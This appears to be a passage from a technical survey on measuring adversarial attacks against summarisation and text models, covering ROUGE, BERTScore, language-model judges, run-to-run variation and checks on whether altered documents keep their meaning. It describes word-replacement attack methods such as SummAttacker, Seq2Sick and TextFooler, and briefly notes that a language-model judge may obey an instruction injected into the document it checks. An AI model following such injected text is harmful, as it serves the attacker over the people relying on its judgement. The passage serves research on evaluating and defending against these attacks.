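A fall in ROUGE is a graded measure, so it avoids the all-or-nothing results of the position test. It still counts words rather than facts. Here are two invented replacements for "milosevic orders army back to barracks", scored against that summary:

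| New summary | Accurate? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yugoslav leader sends troops back to base | yes | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| milosevic orders nato back to barracks | no | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The accurate summary shares only "back" and "to" with the original. The false one keeps five of the six words and changes the one that says whose soldiers are leaving. A researcher who counted any ROUGE-1 score below 0.5 as a successful attack would count the accurate summary as a success and the false one as a failure.

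Comparing with a reference leads to a different mistake. Suppose the human-written reference is "yugoslav leader sends troops back to base". The original summary and the false summary about NATO both have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.31 against it, because losing "army", which is not in the reference, does not lower the score. All three ROUGE scores stay the same, so the measured damage is zero.

ROUGE against the model's original summary measures how much the attack changed the wording, while a fall in ROUGE against the reference summary is meant to show a loss of quality.

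For BERTScore, which credits synonyms, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula for recall:

$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(x_i, \hat{x}_j)$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of a token in the reference text and $\hat{x}_j$ is the embedding of a token in the new text. Each reference token's score is its similarity to the closest token in the new text, and the overall score is the average of these. According to the guide, BERTScore agrees with human judgement better than ROUGE and BLEU do, particularly for paraphrases.

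It can still rank the false Milosevic summary above the accurate one. Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, reworded ones have a similarity of 0.8 with their best match, and "army" and "nato" have a similarity of 0.6. The accurate summary then scores (2 + 4 × 0.8)/6, or 0.87, and the false one scores (5 + 0.6)/6, or 0.93. The gap is much smaller than with ROUGE, but the false summary still scores higher because one wrong word among six barely lowers the average.

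### Checking the facts against the document

A factual-consistency score compares the summary with the source document instead of with another summary, so it needs no reference summary. Bhatnagar and colleagues use one such score, AlignScore, alongside BERTScore. In principle, AlignScore should give a low score to the claim that Milosevic had ordered NATO back to barracks.

A summary produced after an attack can be scored against the altered document, which tests whether the summariser made something up, or against the unaltered one, which tests whether the summary would mislead someone about the original story. The two scores can disagree whenever the attacker has changed a fact in the document.

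Omissions are harder to detect with a consistency score, because a summary can leave out the most important fact and still be fully consistent with its source. When Thota and Nilizadeh's attack removed the request to shower in pairs from the summary of the Samara story, the rest of the summary could have been entirely true. Evaluations therefore also need a measure of coverage.

### Language models as judges

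Many researchers now use a language model to rate summaries. It can detect paraphrases and omissions and take the source document into account, but it also has faults that matter for measuring attacks.

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) lists several weaknesses that earlier research had found in language models used as judges. In criterion confusion, a judge mixes up qualities it should rate separately, for example by lowering a score for accuracy because of clumsy grammar. Ratings can also change with the wording of the prompt, the order in which the judge sees two texts, and the length of the texts. Length is a particular problem here because an attack may change a summary's length without making it less accurate.

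Vasava and Jiang examined two judges trained for the task, Themis (about 8 billion parameters) and Prometheus (about 7 billion). They had GPT-4o add errors to summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, with a set number of errors of one type in each summary. Four types affected readability: wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, misspellings and changes of order. The other four affected content: swapped names, wrong numbers or dates, pronouns that refer to the wrong thing, and negations or antonyms. The judges rated the summaries from 1 to 5, and the researchers traced how each rating developed inside the model.

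Themis's ratings settled at 2 for swapped names and for negations or antonyms, around 3 for the other five types of error, and 4 for wrong tenses. A wrong number or date therefore lowered a summary's rating about as much as a misspelling did. Prometheus rated swapped names and negations 1 and most other errors 4, though with less confidence.

Counting an attack as successful when Themis gives a rating of 3 or lower would include summaries with a few spelling mistakes, while requiring a 2 might exclude a summary with the wrong death toll. Vasava and Jiang also included only pairs in which the error changed the judge's rating, because their method traces the cause of that change. The results therefore don't show how often the judges missed an error altogether.

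In a prompt injection attack, a judge that reads the altered document to check the summary also reads the injected instruction and may follow it. Giving the judge the unaltered document avoids this, but the judge may still see the attacker's text in the summary.

### Finding the part that changed

A long summary can stay almost the same while one name, number or conclusion changes. Li and colleagues argue that a score for the whole text hides this, and propose comparing summaries segment by segment. They split each text at punctuation marks and represent each segment by the average of its tokens' hidden states. They then match the segments of the two texts using optimal transport, which looks for the pairing with the lowest total distance. The method concentrates on the segments that are furthest from their matches.

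Suppose four of a summary's five segments have a similarity of 1 to their counterparts and the fifth has a similarity of 0.4. The average of 0.88 suggests a minor change, but the lowest value shows that one segment now reports something different.

Li and colleagues designed this as a training method, so it would need some adapting to judge attacks. During training, the model processes the same reference summary twice, once with the clean document and once with the altered one, so the segments contain the same words and only the hidden states differ. Judging an attack means comparing two summaries with different wording and perhaps a different number of segments.

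Splitting at punctuation also doesn't help with Gigaword headlines, which are usually a single segment. Averaging hidden states within a segment could hide a changed number, as averaging over a whole summary does, but on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues suggest dividing texts into separate factual statements and giving more weight to those with names, numbers or conclusions, but they leave this for future work.

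### What the success rate is a share of

Even with an agreed criterion, a success rate depends on which inputs it includes. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives an example with 200 film reviews. The classifier got 43 of them wrong before any attack, so the library attacked the other 157 and succeeded on 128.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 128/157 | 81.5% |
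| Successes as a share of all reviews | 128/200 | 64% |
| Accuracy under attack | 29/200 | 14.5% |

All three figures describe the same experiment. OpenAttack, another software library, divides the number of successes by the number of attacked instances, so its rate depends on whether reviews the model already got wrong count as attacked. Two papers that report an "attack success rate" may have used different denominators.

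The choice is harder for summaries because there is no clear point at which a summary is already wrong. A researcher could leave out documents whose original summary has a low ROUGE score or a factual error, but the cut-off would affect the result. If every document is included, some summaries would meet the criterion without an attack. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, left the lead sentence out of 8.55% of summaries of unaltered documents and 9.77% after synonym replacement. Counting every missing lead sentence after replacement as a success would give a figure eight times the actual increase.

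### Summaries that change without an attack

The older summarisers used greedy or beam search, which involves no random choices, so any change in the summary came from the change to the document. Current language models usually choose each word at random according to its probability. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is by dividing the logits before softmax. In the earlier example with logits of 5, 4 and 1, "terrorism" has a probability of 0.72 at a temperature of 1, which rises to 0.80 at a temperature of 0.7. Even at the lower temperature, the model would write "terror" about one time in five without any change to the document.

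*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts to measure how much models' answers vary between runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. The average word overlap between two answers (the number of words they share divided by the number that occur in either) was below 0.52.

Models can produce different outputs from identical prompts even at a temperature of zero, a setting meant to remove randomness by always choosing the most probable word. GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with identical prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. With slightly altered prompts, the figures rose to 57% and 27%. A researcher who tested only the altered prompts would attribute all of that variation to the alterations, although a good part of it occurs without them.

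Some of the remaining variation comes from the hardware. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared the probabilities models gave to tokens on different graphics processors and with different numbers of requests processed together. The probabilities changed slightly from run to run. Models whose probabilities are mostly close to 0 or 1 were less affected, as were shorter answers, which contain fewer tokens that can vary. A long summary with several points where the likeliest words have nearly equal probabilities would be the most affected.

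Small changes to a prompt may alter the answer little more than running the same prompt again. In an example from *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' answers, five runs on Gemini 2.0 Flash of the same prompt, which did not ask for a summary, had an average word overlap of 42.4%. Six answers to slightly reworded prompts had an average overlap of 37.8% with the answer to the original prompt. The difference is under five percentage points and could be chance, since there were so few runs of only one prompt. Without the repeated runs for comparison, the 37.8% would look like strong evidence of sensitivity to wording.

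The choice of measure affects the baseline too. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) compared 45 pairs of repeated answers to each question from a company's question-answering system. The average BERTScore was 0.90 and the average BLEU score was 0.49, because the answers mostly meant the same thing in different words. If a study of attacks on such a system counted any BLEU score below 0.5 as a success, it would count an average pair of answers to the same unaltered question as a successful attack.

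For summaries, Bhatnagar and colleagues propose a stability coefficient. They score each of $k$ summaries of the same document and subtract the largest difference between any two scores from 1:

$$\epsilon = 1 - \max_{i<j} |x_i - x_j|$$

For the 100 summaries of one article described earlier, whose BERTScores ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, the coefficient is 0.70. If an attack lowered a single summary's BERTScore by 0.2, the drop would be well within that range. The coefficient is deliberately pessimistic. It can only stay the same or fall as runs are added, so two models need the same number of runs for a fair comparison. It can miss changes in content, since two summaries may have equal scores against the reference but report different facts. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore also compare the summaries with one another.

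A fairer test of an attack would run the summariser several times on the unaltered document $x$ and several times on the altered document $\hat{x}$, and compare how often the summaries meet the criterion:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{criterion met} \mid \hat{x}) - P(\text{criterion met} \mid x)$$

This matters most for black-box attacks, which query the summariser repeatedly until an output meets the attacker's criterion. Suppose word replacements have no effect, and 1% of runs meet the criterion by chance. A search with 269 queries, the number estimated earlier for a 30-word sentence, would still have a probability of $1 - 0.99^{269}$, or 93%, of meeting it at least once. Rerunning the summariser on the document the search found would expose the mistake, because only about 1% of the new runs would meet the criterion.

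The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on influencing AI search engines, describes a study in which Schulte and colleagues found an overlap of only about 0.34 to 0.42 between the sources an engine used on different days. Repeats within 24 hours varied about as much. Schulte and colleagues suggest seven or eight repetitions per prompt as a starting point, but this number comes from a small set of Swiss queries, and the survey recommends repeating until the margin of error is small enough for the decision at hand. If half of eight summaries of a single document meet the criterion, the standard error is about 18 percentage points, so only a very large effect would stand out.

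## Checking whether an altered document keeps its meaning

Even if running a summariser several times shows that an attack changed the summary, the summariser may not have made a mistake, because the attacker may have changed what the document says. Studies of attacks therefore also need to measure how much of the document's original meaning remains.

In 2019, Michel and colleagues criticised most research on attacking text-to-text models, including Seq2Sick, for not checking whether the altered input kept its meaning. Under their criterion, an adversarial example keeps the meaning of the source and destroys the meaning of the output. They point out that if attacks are judged only by their effect on the output, "he's very friendly" is a valid adversarial version of "he's very adversarial", although it means the opposite.

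### Scoring the source and the output together

Let $a$ be the similarity between the model's original output and the reference, and $b$ the similarity between its output after the attack and the same reference. The damage, $d_{tgt}$, is the share of the original score that the attack removes:

$$d_{tgt} = \max\left\{0,\; 1 - \frac{b}{a}\right\}$$

Damage is the drop in score divided by the original score, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 is a damage of 0.4. This division makes results comparable across languages and models, since a good translator starts with a higher score and can lose more. If the attack improves the output, the damage is zero.

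A similarity score $s_{src}$ between the original source $x$ and its altered version $\hat{x}$ measures how much meaning remains there. The attack's success is the sum of the two numbers:

$$S = s_{src}(x, \hat{x}) + d_{tgt}$$

The threshold is 1 because $S > 1$ means that $d_{tgt} > 1 - s_{src}$, so the output has lost more than the source has. If the altered source has a similarity of 0.8, it has lost 0.2, so the output must lose more than a fifth of its score. Michel and colleagues recommend reporting both $s_{src}$ and $d_{tgt}$, and using their sum only when a single figure is necessary.

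They give two examples of attacks on a French-to-English translator that misspelled words in the source:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original source | Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès. | C'était en Juillet 1969. |
| Altered source | Ilss le réinvestissent dierctement en engagaent plus de procès. | C'étiat en Jiullet 1969. |
| Original output | They direct it directly by engaging more cases. | This was in July 1969. |
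| Attacked output | de plus. | This is. in 1969. |
| Source similarity | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Damage to output | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| $S$ | 1.65 | 0.54 |

The failing case is debatable, because a French reader would understand "Jiullet" at once. Two misspellings in such a short sentence nearly halve the similarity score. The translation also lost the month, but the measured damage is zero. The reference is "This is from July, 1969", and the attacked output gains enough from matching "This is" to make up for losing "July".

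Long documents cause a different problem. Replacing one word in a 700-word article leaves 99.9% of the words unchanged. If source similarity is measured by word overlap, the attack counts as successful once the summary loses slightly more than 0.1% of its score, even if the new word reverses the article's main claim. Michel and colleagues tested their method on translation, where the source and the output are about the same length.

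One proposal for targeted keyword attacks is that the output score should take account of whether the keyword is present, and the source score should take account of whether it is absent. This would penalise Seq2Sick for writing "police" into a source document. It would not penalise Seq2Sick for writing "detectives", which it did in one of its "police arrest" examples.

### How well overlap scores match human ratings

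The framework works with any measure of similarity, and human judgement is the standard for the others. Michel and colleagues asked raters to compare two sentences on this scale:

| Rating | Relation between the two sentences |
|---|---|
| 0 | Completely different meanings, or one sentence is meaningless |
| 1 | Same topic, different meaning |
| 2 | Some key information differs |
| 3 | Same key information, different details |
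| 4 | Essentially the same meaning, but some wording is unnatural |
| 5 | Essentially the same meaning, and both are well formed |

French speakers rated 900 pairs of source sentences, each an original and a copy with one, two or three words changed. English speakers rated 1,200 pairs of translations and references. Two people rated each pair, and if they disagreed, a third person decided.

The researchers then calculated how closely three automatic scores followed the ratings. One was BLEU. Another, METEOR, also gives credit for synonyms and for different forms of the same word. The third, chrF, compares sequences of one to six characters. It averages precision $P$ and recall $R$ over these lengths and combines them, giving recall more weight:

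$$\text{chrF} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 2$$

For example, "closes" and "closed" are different words to BLEU, but they share most of their shorter character sequences, so their chrF is 0.59.

On the French sources, the correlation with human ratings was 0.415 for BLEU, 0.440 for METEOR and 0.586 for chrF. On the English outputs, it was 0.357 for BLEU, 0.478 for METEOR and 0.497 for chrF. Even at its highest correlation, 0.586, chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings.

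Ninety percent of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 0.78. A chrF above 0.78 doesn't guarantee a high rating, though. Replacing "close" with "open" in the earlier sentence about the harbour bridge reverses the council's decision, but the original and altered sentences have a chrF of about 0.90.

Michel and colleagues used chrF on both sides to compare their attacks. These are the averages for the French-to-English LSTM with whole-word tokens:

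| Allowed replacements | Source similarity | Damage to output | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 |
| Misspellings | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 |

Unrestricted replacement damaged the output most but also changed the source most. Only misspellings averaged above 1 for every language and model. Scoring with chrF favours misspellings, because swapping two letters leaves most character sequences intact. With METEOR, nearest-neighbour replacements preserved the source better than misspellings did in Czech and German. chrF's correlation with human ratings was also lowest for misspellings, at 0.383.

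### Training on altered sentences

If an altered sentence means something new, its old translation is no longer correct, and a model trained on that pair learns a mistake. Michel and colleagues tested whether this matters by training translation models on altered sentences paired with the original reference translations. Before this training, misspellings lowered the French-to-English model's chrF by 23.6%. Training only on sentences with unrestricted replacements did not help, as misspellings then lowered chrF by 25.7%. Training only on misspelled sentences reduced the drop to 15.7%.

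Training on unrestricted replacements also harmed translation of unaltered text, lowering chrF from 55.67 to 53.39. Training on misspellings left the score almost unchanged at 55.60. Using equal numbers of original and altered sentences removed nearly all of the harm from unrestricted replacements, but still didn't make the model more resistant to misspellings.

The harm to ordinary translation fits the idea that the model learned from incorrect pairs. The gain in robustness is weaker evidence for keeping the meaning intact, because the model trained on misspellings was tested on the same kind of error. The researchers did not test the trained models against the other two attacks.

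### Seq2Sick's own checks

Cheng and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence that Seq2Sick makes only small changes to its inputs: the number of changed words, the BLEU score between the original and altered inputs, perplexity and sentiment. The number of changed words doesn't reflect what the new words mean, and BLEU adds almost no information to it. Both would score replacing "ordered" with "commanded" the same as replacing it with "jean-sebastien".

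Awkward sentences tend to have high perplexity, because a language model finds them improbable.

| Input | DUC-2003 | DUC-2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102.02 | 121.09 |
| After non-overlapping attack | 114.02 | 149.15 |
| After one-keyword attack | 159.54 | 199.01 |
| After two-keyword attack | 352.12 | 384.80 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the altered sentences keep their original syntactic structure. This is plausible for the non-overlapping attack, but less so for the two-keyword attack, which more than triples perplexity. If the whole increase on DUC-2003 came from the changed words, which average 5.57 in a sentence of 35.5 words, each new word would be roughly 2,700 times less probable than the one it replaced. The same calculation gives a factor of about four for the non-overlapping attack.

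Low perplexity doesn't show that an altered document has kept its meaning. "The council voted to open the bridge" is as fluent as "The council voted to close the bridge", but means the opposite.

To check whether its attack preserved meaning, the Seq2Sick paper ran an online sentiment classifier on 500 DUC-2003 sentences before and after altering them. The predicted sentiment changed for 11 sentences (2.2%). The paper takes this as proof that almost all the altered sentences keep the same "semantic classification".

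A sentiment classifier sorts texts into a few categories, such as positive and negative, and ignores most of what a news sentence reports. Replacing "congolese rebels" with "nordic detectives" changes who did something but is unlikely to change the category. The same is true of most changes to names, places, dates and numbers, which are the facts that most need to be right in a summary. A useful comparison would have been to replace names at random and count how often the category changed. If that figure were also about 2%, the test could not detect this kind of change.

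Sentiment is a better check when the attacked model is a sentiment classifier, because if the sentiment is unchanged, so is the correct label. But *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the meaning changes and the sentiment does not. A reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" they had ever seen, and the word-replacement attack TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". People still gave the whole review the most negative rating, presumably because of the rest of the text.

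Human raters judged that 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks in that study preserved the sentiment of the review. Mozes and colleagues also asked people to fool the classifier by replacing words while keeping the meaning. They succeeded on 48.8% of reviews, but only 58% of those successes kept the sentiment, which suggests that people also find it hard to change a model's answer without changing the text's meaning.

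### Sentence encoders

A sentence encoder should come closer to measuring meaning, because it represents the whole text as an embedding. Chen and colleagues used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder to compare documents before and after their attack, SummAttacker. Three PhD students also rated samples of the original and altered documents from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Encoder similarity | Semantic rating, before and after | Grammar rating, before and after |
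|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 0.96 | 4.4, 4.1 | 4.7, 4.5 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.94 | 4.4, 4.0 | 4.6, 4.2 |

The ratings fell only slightly, but they probably don't measure whether the meaning stayed the same. The original documents also received a semantic rating, 4.4, so the raters seem to have judged whether each text made sense on its own. A clearly written document could score 5 even if its claims had changed. In one example, SummAttacker replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire" in a report that winds had pushed a fire towards a ski resort. The new sentence makes sense, but its meaning has changed because people light bonfires on purpose.

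The encoder did compare the two versions, but a high similarity for a whole document can hide a large change in one sentence. Suppose a document has 30 sentences of equal weight, and its embedding is the sum of their embeddings. Each sentence embedding has length 1, and the sentences are unrelated, so the cosine similarity between any two is 0. An attacker replaces one sentence with a new one that has a similarity of 0.2 to the old one and 0 to the rest. The similarity between the two documents is then:

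$$\frac{29 \times 1 + 0.2}{\sqrt{30} \times \sqrt{30}} = \frac{29.2}{30} \approx 0.97$$

Replacing two sentences with completely unrelated ones would still leave a similarity of 0.93, close to the 0.94 reported for SummAttacker on news articles. Sentences in a real article share a topic, so changes lower the similarity even less. If every pair of sentences had a similarity of 0.5, except for the original sentence and its replacement, replacing one sentence would leave a similarity of 0.998.

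Real encoders show a similar effect, although they don't simply add sentences together. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) found that similarity was higher when the encoder processed a whole text rather than only the replaced word and seven words on either side.

As with summaries, the remedy is to compare the two versions part by part, here sentence by sentence, and report the lowest similarity (0.2 in the 30-sentence example) as well as the average. Li and Liu's similarity score of 72.8 for their paraphrases is more informative than a score for the whole article because it covers only the replaced sentences. If the attack can move or add sentences, each sentence in either version should be compared with the most similar one in the other. This matches a moved sentence to its original and shows that an inserted instruction has no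 counterpart.

Comparing sentences doesn't help if the encoder misses a change within a sentence. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) gives an example in which the Universal Sentence Encoder assigns "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty" gives 0.89. Herel and colleagues attribute this to the training of such encoders, which largely involves predicting words or sentences from their context. Opposites often appear in the same contexts, so their embeddings are similar.

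Chiang and Lee found the same weakness in news texts. As they replaced more words, similarity fell no faster with antonyms than with synonyms. It stayed at roughly 0.80 or above even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones. Many attacks require a similarity above about 0.85, and some set a lower threshold.

An attack that tries many candidates can end up exploiting these errors. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) points out that when an attack uses a second model to check meaning and succeeds, it is unclear whether the target model or the checking model made the mistake. In one of its examples, the target correctly recognised that the altered sentence contradicted the original, but the checking model's similarity score did not reflect the contradiction, so the attack would have counted the target's correct answer as an error.

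### Audits of published attacks

Several groups have asked people to judge whether the altered texts from published attacks keep their meaning. Those attacks targeted classifiers, so the results are not failure rates for attacks on summarisers. But attacks on summarisers often use the same sources of replacement words and the same automatic checks.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and an attack that uses a genetic algorithm. Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" two texts were. Morris and colleagues argued that this is misleading because texts that differ by a few words look similar even if their meanings differ. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set 4 as the minimum acceptable average. TextFooler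 averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one case, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

The researchers then tightened TextFooler's rules. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence-encoder similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered text, and added a grammar checker.

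| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0%, 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2%, 5.3% |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6%, 10.6% |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. Most of the reduction came from the stricter rule for individual words. On IMDB, removing only that rule raised the success rate from 13.9% to 87.1%, while removing only the sentence encoder raised it to 45.0%. TextAttack's version of Seq2Sick has neither the stricter word rule nor the sentence encoder.

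Looser rules can also make a search method look better than it is. TextFooler's reported success rates were higher than those of the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, although it needed over 40 times as many queries.

Chiang and Lee examined the replacement words chosen by PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet but ignores which sense of a word the text uses. For example, "commend" can replace "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", but "urge" is a synonym for a different sense of the word. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in some other sense. Software determined the sense of each original word, so some replacements may be misclassified.

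Other sources of replacements did worse. Of 30 candidates from embeddings adjusted for synonyms, the kind TextFooler and TextAttack's Seq2Sick use, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense. When BERT filled in a hidden word, the average was 0.08. SummAttacker also gets its candidates from a language model, and it filters out antonyms but doesn't require the remaining candidates to be synonyms. Chiang and Lee's definition is strict, since a word that WordNet doesn't list as a synonym can still fit a particular sentence. Even so, it is unlikely that most of the other candidates would preserve the meaning.

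The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues added also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct news texts, and the checker reported only 0.97 errors per text. The stricter version of TextFooler often used such verb forms because their embeddings are close to those of the original words and the checker doesn't flag them.

Herel and colleagues calculated a "real" success rate, which counts an attack only if people agree that the meaning survived. Five people rated the altered texts from 1 to 4, and an average of 2.5 was enough to pass. For TextFooler with the Universal Sentence Encoder, the rates were:

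| Dataset | Reported success rate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% |

They say in their abstract that up to 70% of the adversarial examples should be discarded, but the Yelp figures imply about 92%. The true share could be even higher, because the instructions were to judge whether the texts had a "similar meaning", wording of the kind Morris and colleagues had warned against. The real rates are estimates from about 100 examples per dataset.

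Herel and colleagues built a new encoder by averaging embeddings from seven classifiers trained on labelled data. It gives "so good" and "so bad" a similarity of 0.63, and "so good" and "so tasty" a similarity of 0.95. With this encoder, TextFooler's real success rate rose to 61.4% on Rotten Tomatoes and 36.7% on Yelp. But some of the classifiers were trained to recognise sentiment or emotion, and one was trained on Yelp reviews, so the encoder might be much worse at detecting a changed name or number in a news article.

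These audits probably overstate how often attacks that replace few words change a document's meaning. TextFooler replaced about nine of 39 words in the news texts that Chiang and Lee studied, while SummAttacker replaces one word in a Gigaword sentence. However, small changes can matter more in summarisation, because one wrong name can make a summary false, while a review can lose several details and still keep its correct label.

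### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model predicts whether one sentence must be true if another is. This can reveal a contradiction that an encoder misses. Testing both directions can also detect missing information. "The council closed the bridge for repairs" entails "The council closed the bridge", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first because it gives no reason for the closure.

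Two sentences that entail each other are logically equivalent. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) uses this rule to filter paraphrases written by a language model, then uses the paraphrases to test entailment models. These models may be sensitive to wording, so a filter based on one can make the same mistakes the study is meant to detect.

*D-Judge* (2026), a study of rewriting chatbot answers to disrupt attacks, compared a two-way entailment test with human judgement on 100 rewritten answers. The test agreed with people in 73% of cases, and 90% of the rewrites it accepted kept the same useful information. It matched human judgement better than embedding similarity did.

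The counts can be calculated from these percentages and the test's recall of 72%. People judged that 75 rewrites kept the information and 25 did not. The test accepted 54 of the 75 acceptable rewrites and rejected the other 21. It also accepted 6 of the 25 bad ones, almost a quarter.

The 90% figure depends on most of the rewrites being acceptable. If only 25 of 100 had been acceptable, then with the same error rates, 18 acceptable rewrites and 18 bad ones would have passed, so only half of the accepted texts would have kept the information. An attack that proposes many unsuitable words is closer to this case. The raters also had a narrower task than checking a news article, because they judged whether two answers gave a reader the same amount of information to act on.

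### Language models as meaning checkers

Recent studies often ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to check reworded questions, and compared its verdicts with those of two people on 150 examples. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other. The two people's agreement with each other was 0.634, about the same as the model's agreement with them. This is encouraging for short questions, but the limited agreement between the two people also means human judgement is a less certain standard than a single average rating suggests.

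A model told to preserve meaning may still change it, so its output needs checking. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) describes an attack that rewrites text in styles that AI judges tend to favour, with instructions not to change the meaning. To check this, GPT-5 scored each type of edit from −1 to 1. Edits targeting sentiment scored 0.887 and those targeting authority scored 0.717, both lower than structural changes. Scoring edits one at a time, like comparing single sentences, keeps the unchanged text from hiding a bad edit.

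Some attacks combine several checks. In the attack on fact-checking systems by Bethany and colleagues, a rewritten claim must meet a minimum similarity to the original, pass a yes-or-no test of whether the core assertion is the same, and read as correct, natural English. The yes-or-no test suits a single claim, but a news article contains dozens of assertions, so the test would have to cover all of them, or at least those in the summary.

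A checking model can also be too lenient or too strict, and testing it on known cases helps reveal this. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, a collection of text-altering tools from IBM, had Llama-3.3-70B judge whether 313 pairs of texts had the same meaning. On average, it said yes for 67% of edits meant to preserve the meaning and 15% of edits meant to change it, so it wasn't approving everything. Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, to check that the model wasn't approving texts merely because they were almost identical.

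The model still made at least one doubtful decision. It accepted a version of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which is hard to read as the same question. The test also used only six source texts, all much simpler than a news article.

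## When a changed summary is the right answer

Researchers who want valid adversarial examples discard an altered document if its meaning has changed. Such a document can still be a useful test, because a good summary should change when the facts do. If an edit changes the council's vote from closing the harbour bridge to opening it, a summary that still reports a closure is wrong.

### Four cases

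An alteration either keeps or changes the document's meaning, and the meaning of the summary then either stays the same or changes.

| | Summary keeps its meaning | Summary changes its meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Document keeps its meaning | correct | failure |
| Document changes its meaning | failure | correct, if the summary reports the new fact |

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, tested whether chatbots react too much to changes in wording and too little to changes in meaning. One model, which gave technical help with the Ubuntu operating system, did both. Niu and Bansal scored how well the technical verbs in its replies matched those in human replies. Paraphrasing the conversation lowered the score from 5.94 to 4.25, although the right reply was the same. Negating the main verb barely changed the score, to 6.06,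 although the old reply should no longer have fitted.

Summaries complicate the table in two ways. A summary should stay the same if the attacker changes a fact it doesn't mention, and a summary that does change can still be wrong. For example, if the attacker changes "close" to "open" and the model then reports that the council has sold the bridge, the summary matches neither the original text nor the altered one.

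### "Bonfire" and "party"

Chen and colleagues designed SummAttacker to replace words without changing a document's meaning, so when the summary gets worse, they treat it as the summariser's error. In some of their examples, it is less clear that the summariser made an error.

In one source sentence, winds had pushed a wildfire towards the Sun Valley ski area and hundreds more homes were under evacuation orders. The summariser SSTIA produced "hundreds more homes evacuated as wildfire threatens ski resort". After SummAttacker replaced "wildfire" with "bonfire", SSTIA produced "hundreds more homes evacuated as winds push bonfire closer to california ski resort".

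"Bonfire" and the added detail about the winds are both faithful to the altered sentence. "California" is an error, because neither version names a state and Sun Valley is in Idaho. Yet "bonfire" lowers the ROUGE-1 score more than "california" does. Against the human-written reference, which mentions an Idaho wildfire, the attacked summary scores 0.44. Changing "bonfire" back to "wildfire" would raise the score to 0.52, while deleting "california" would raise it only to 0.46.

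In the Obama example, where "party" replaced "government", BART produced "obama urges voters to back gop economic policies". "Urges voters to" is a harmless rewording of "says voters should", and mentioning a party is faithful because the altered sentence attributes the policies to Obama's party. The error is naming the wrong party. Chen and colleagues found that "gop" occurred with "party" six times as often as with "government", so BART's output may reflect that association rather than information about which party Obama belongs to.

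Two other examples are easier to classify. BART plainly failed when "conference" was misspelled as "confecence". The typo doesn't change what the sentence means, but the new summary placed a meeting of European and Mediterranean ministers in Greece, which the sentence doesn't mention. In the other example, replacing "spokesman" with "spokesperson" changed the summary from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". The sentence identifies Fidel Ramos as the president, so the summary kept its meaning, although Chen and colleagues present it as an example of lost or inconsistent information.

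### Too much resistance to change

DASum, the summariser that Chen and colleagues trained to resist attacks, summarised both versions of the fire story as "winds push wildfire closer to sun valley ski area". They present this as the consistent answer. A person might also guess that "bonfire" was a mistake, since bonfires rarely force hundreds of households to leave. But DASum was trained on altered documents paired with the old reference summaries, which rewards a model for ignoring a replacement even when it changes the facts.

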